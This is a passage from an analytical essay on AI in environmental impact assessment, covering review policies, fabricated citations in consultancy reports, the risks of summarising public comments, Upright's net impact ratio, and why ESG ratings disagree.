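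Bond and Dusík (2025) surveyed 20 people for *Artificial intelligence in impact assessment*. Screening and summarising conclusions were among the stages where respondents reported using AI most. Only one respondent, a consultant whose firm specialises in AI, said that they always used it at any stage. Bond and Dusík had approached people already working on the subject, including staff of development banks, so ordinary consultants may well use it less.

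The respondents expected consultants to move from writing text to checking it, and worried that junior staff would get fewer chances to learn. This could eventually weaken the checking, since people usually learn to spot a bad water study by writing water studies themselves. The respondents disagreed about the effect on authorities. AI might let a small environment ministry examine a consultant's 700 pages properly for the first time, or the ministry might hand the whole review to a model.

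### Human review

The US Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and approves many mines and energy projects on it, has rules for the use of AI. Its secretary, Doug Burgum, launched an AI initiative in September 2025 (Richards, 2025, *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department*). A more detailed policy followed in February 2026. *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026) makes human review a "required practice" for any AI output that goes into an official document. Staff "should" also state that they used AI, which is weaker than a requirement. The policy covers the department's employees and contractors, but it doesn't mention environmental reviews, and it may not cover a consultant who works for the developer.

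The policy suggests checking AI output against independent sources but doesn't say how much a reviewer must check, which could be a lot. A 150-page US environmental impact statement, at 500 words a page, is as long as about 59 of the sections in DraftNEPABench. At six references a section, the reviewer would have about 350 to look up, though many would probably be to the same documents. A reviewer working to the Interior Department's 28-day limit for some energy statements may check only that the draft makes sense and never open the references.

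Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a law firm's advice to businesses, names two legal risks. The documents behind a decision may contain errors, and even if they don't, opponents of a project may use the agency's reliance on AI against it in court. The firm says it is unclear whether judges will defer to a decision that relied on AI. A challenger could argue that the deference the Supreme Court ordered in the Utah railway case covers only judgements that officials made themselves. Domenech isn't worried about such lawsuits, because officials still make the decisions and experts still do the technical work.

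Beveridge & Diamond advises clients to make sure agencies document and supervise their use of AI. Good records would also let the people affected see which documents the model used. McMaster notes that the public may be able to obtain the department's prompts and AI output under the Freedom of Information Act. But people will ask for them only if they know the agency used AI, and the policy doesn't strictly require the agency to tell them.

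### Fabricated sources

No one seems to have reported a confirmed case of AI errors in an environmental assessment. The nearest example is a health care report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador for about 1.6 million Canadian dollars. The report cited research that didn't exist (Fortune, 2025). According to Entrepreneur's *This Government Paid Deloitte $1 Million for a Report*, it also credited real researchers with papers they had never worked on.

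Deloitte said that it hadn't used AI to write the report, only to support "a small number of research citations", and that correcting them didn't affect the findings. That may be true, but it isn't reassuring, because a finding that stays the same when its source turns out not to exist was never based on that source.

The province's case also shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible. A watchdog said it couldn't investigate Deloitte (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). A client that has published a consultant's work also has its own reasons to defend it, and internal emails showed that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to the news site investigating the report.

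Fortune also describes a 237-page Deloitte report for the Australian government in which a researcher noticed made-up papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Western Australia asked for its money back over another AI-aided Deloitte report, which had wrong sums as well as fake references. A case closer to environmental assessment came in November 2026, when an expert witness for the government in a climate lawsuit brought by young Canadians said he had used ChatGPT to help compile sources and had failed to check one of them (The Energy Mix, *Expert’s Credibility Questioned After AI-Generated Sources Surface in Youth Climate Trial*, 2026).

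These cases don't show how common AI errors are, and they probably give a misleading idea of the typical error. A fake reference is the easiest AI error to prove, because anyone can look for the paper and fail to find it. It is much harder to prove that a model left out the herders or chose the most convenient of five real studies, and a human consultant could have done either. The lack of a confirmed case in environmental assessment is therefore weak evidence that the documents are sound.

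Outsiders found the errors in both reports that Fortune describes, which is a reason to worry about rules that give them less chance to check. The Conservation Lands Foundation's *New NEPA Regulations and Guidance* says that the Interior Department's new handbook requires almost no public participation in environmental assessments. The foundation, which campaigns for public land, acknowledges that officials can still choose to consult more widely.

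### Comments from Tribes and local people

The Northern Alaska Environmental Center doesn't object to making old documents easier to search, and thinks a tool for finding open consultations could help people take part. But when it published its post, most of the users testing PermitAI were federal officials, and most of the tools for the public weren't available. PNNL says it is now extending the search functions to the public and to companies that need permits. The gap between companies and villagers may widen if companies get good drafting tools while villagers get only search.

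The group's larger concern is the tool that sorts and summarises public comments. Suppose 500 people comment on a dam: 300 complain about noise, 199 ask about jobs, and one says her family grazes goats in the valley every winter. A summary by theme could easily report noise and jobs but omit the grazing, yet hers may be the only comment that tells the authority something it didn't know. A tired official reading 500 letters might also miss it. A better tool would list the comments that mention a group or place missing from the draft, however few there are.

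The group also fears that agencies will automate or oversimplify their consultation with Tribes and their treatment of hunting and fishing for food. It is an environmental organisation, so its post isn't evidence of what Tribes think. But the 120,000 documents may leave out some of what a Tribe knows about a river, and the Tribe may not want all of it included.

### Company ratings from scientific articles

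Investors have used AI impact accounting for longer than permit officials have. Upright, a Finnish company, sells ratings of the good and harm that companies do, mainly to investors and to companies that want their own score. According to Upright, its software processes millions of scientific articles to find links between products and effects, such as between a medicine and a disease or a fuel and air pollution. Upright estimates the effects of each product a company sells and combines them into a profile of the company under four headings: environment, health, society and knowledge.

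Upright's main figure is the net impact ratio:

net impact ratio = (positive impact − negative impact) ÷ positive impact

A company with 10 units of benefit and 6 of harm scores 40 percent, the same as a company with 100 units of benefit and 60 of harm, which does ten times as much damage. This makes sense for an investor choosing where to put a fixed sum, since it allows companies of different sizes to be compared. It is less useful to the people who suffer the 60 units of harm, because the score offsets their losses with other people's benefits, as any single total does. The units also depend on weights.

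Articles have an advantage over what companies publish about themselves, because the company being rated doesn't write them. But the software can't count an effect that nobody has studied. The first global estimate of the number of people living downstream of large dams came out only in 2010, so software that read the literature in 2009 would have found much less about these people than about electricity. Starting from products may also hide differences in how companies behave. Two companies that sell the same hydroelectric power could get similar scores even if one paid the farmers it displaced and the other didn't.

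No independent study seems to have compared Upright's scores with measured harm to particular groups. Such a study would be difficult because the scores cover many kinds of effect, but researchers could check parts of the scores. For example, they could take companies that Upright rates as heavy water polluters and see whether the water downstream of their plants is more polluted than the water downstream of plants run by similar companies with better scores.

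### Why human raters disagree

Ratings by human analysts often contradict each other. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts.

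| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges the treatment of workers by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Weights | Both count lobbying, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

Weights account for only 6 percent of the differences between agencies' ratings across hundreds of companies, which is surprisingly little given how much trouble they cause in a total for a dam. Both results can hold because changing a few weights may alter most company ratings only slightly, yet reverse the verdict on a single dam whose total is close to zero. The small share still suggests that arguments about weights get too much attention compared with the question of how to measure each harm.

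Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to affect its scores in separate categories. An analyst who admires a firm's climate policy, for example, may score its safety record more generously. A language model that reads a whole company report before scoring could show the same bias. Scoring each category in a separate run, with only the relevant evidence, might reduce this bias. Similarly, scoring each traveller separately in the travel-plan experiment gave steadier results for large groups.

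Nobody seems to have repeated this breakdown with AI-generated ratings. AI raters would probably agree more than the six agencies did, especially if they used the same language model and list of categories. Investors would find that convenient, but raters that share a model also share its errors, so close agreement would be weak evidence that the ratings were right.
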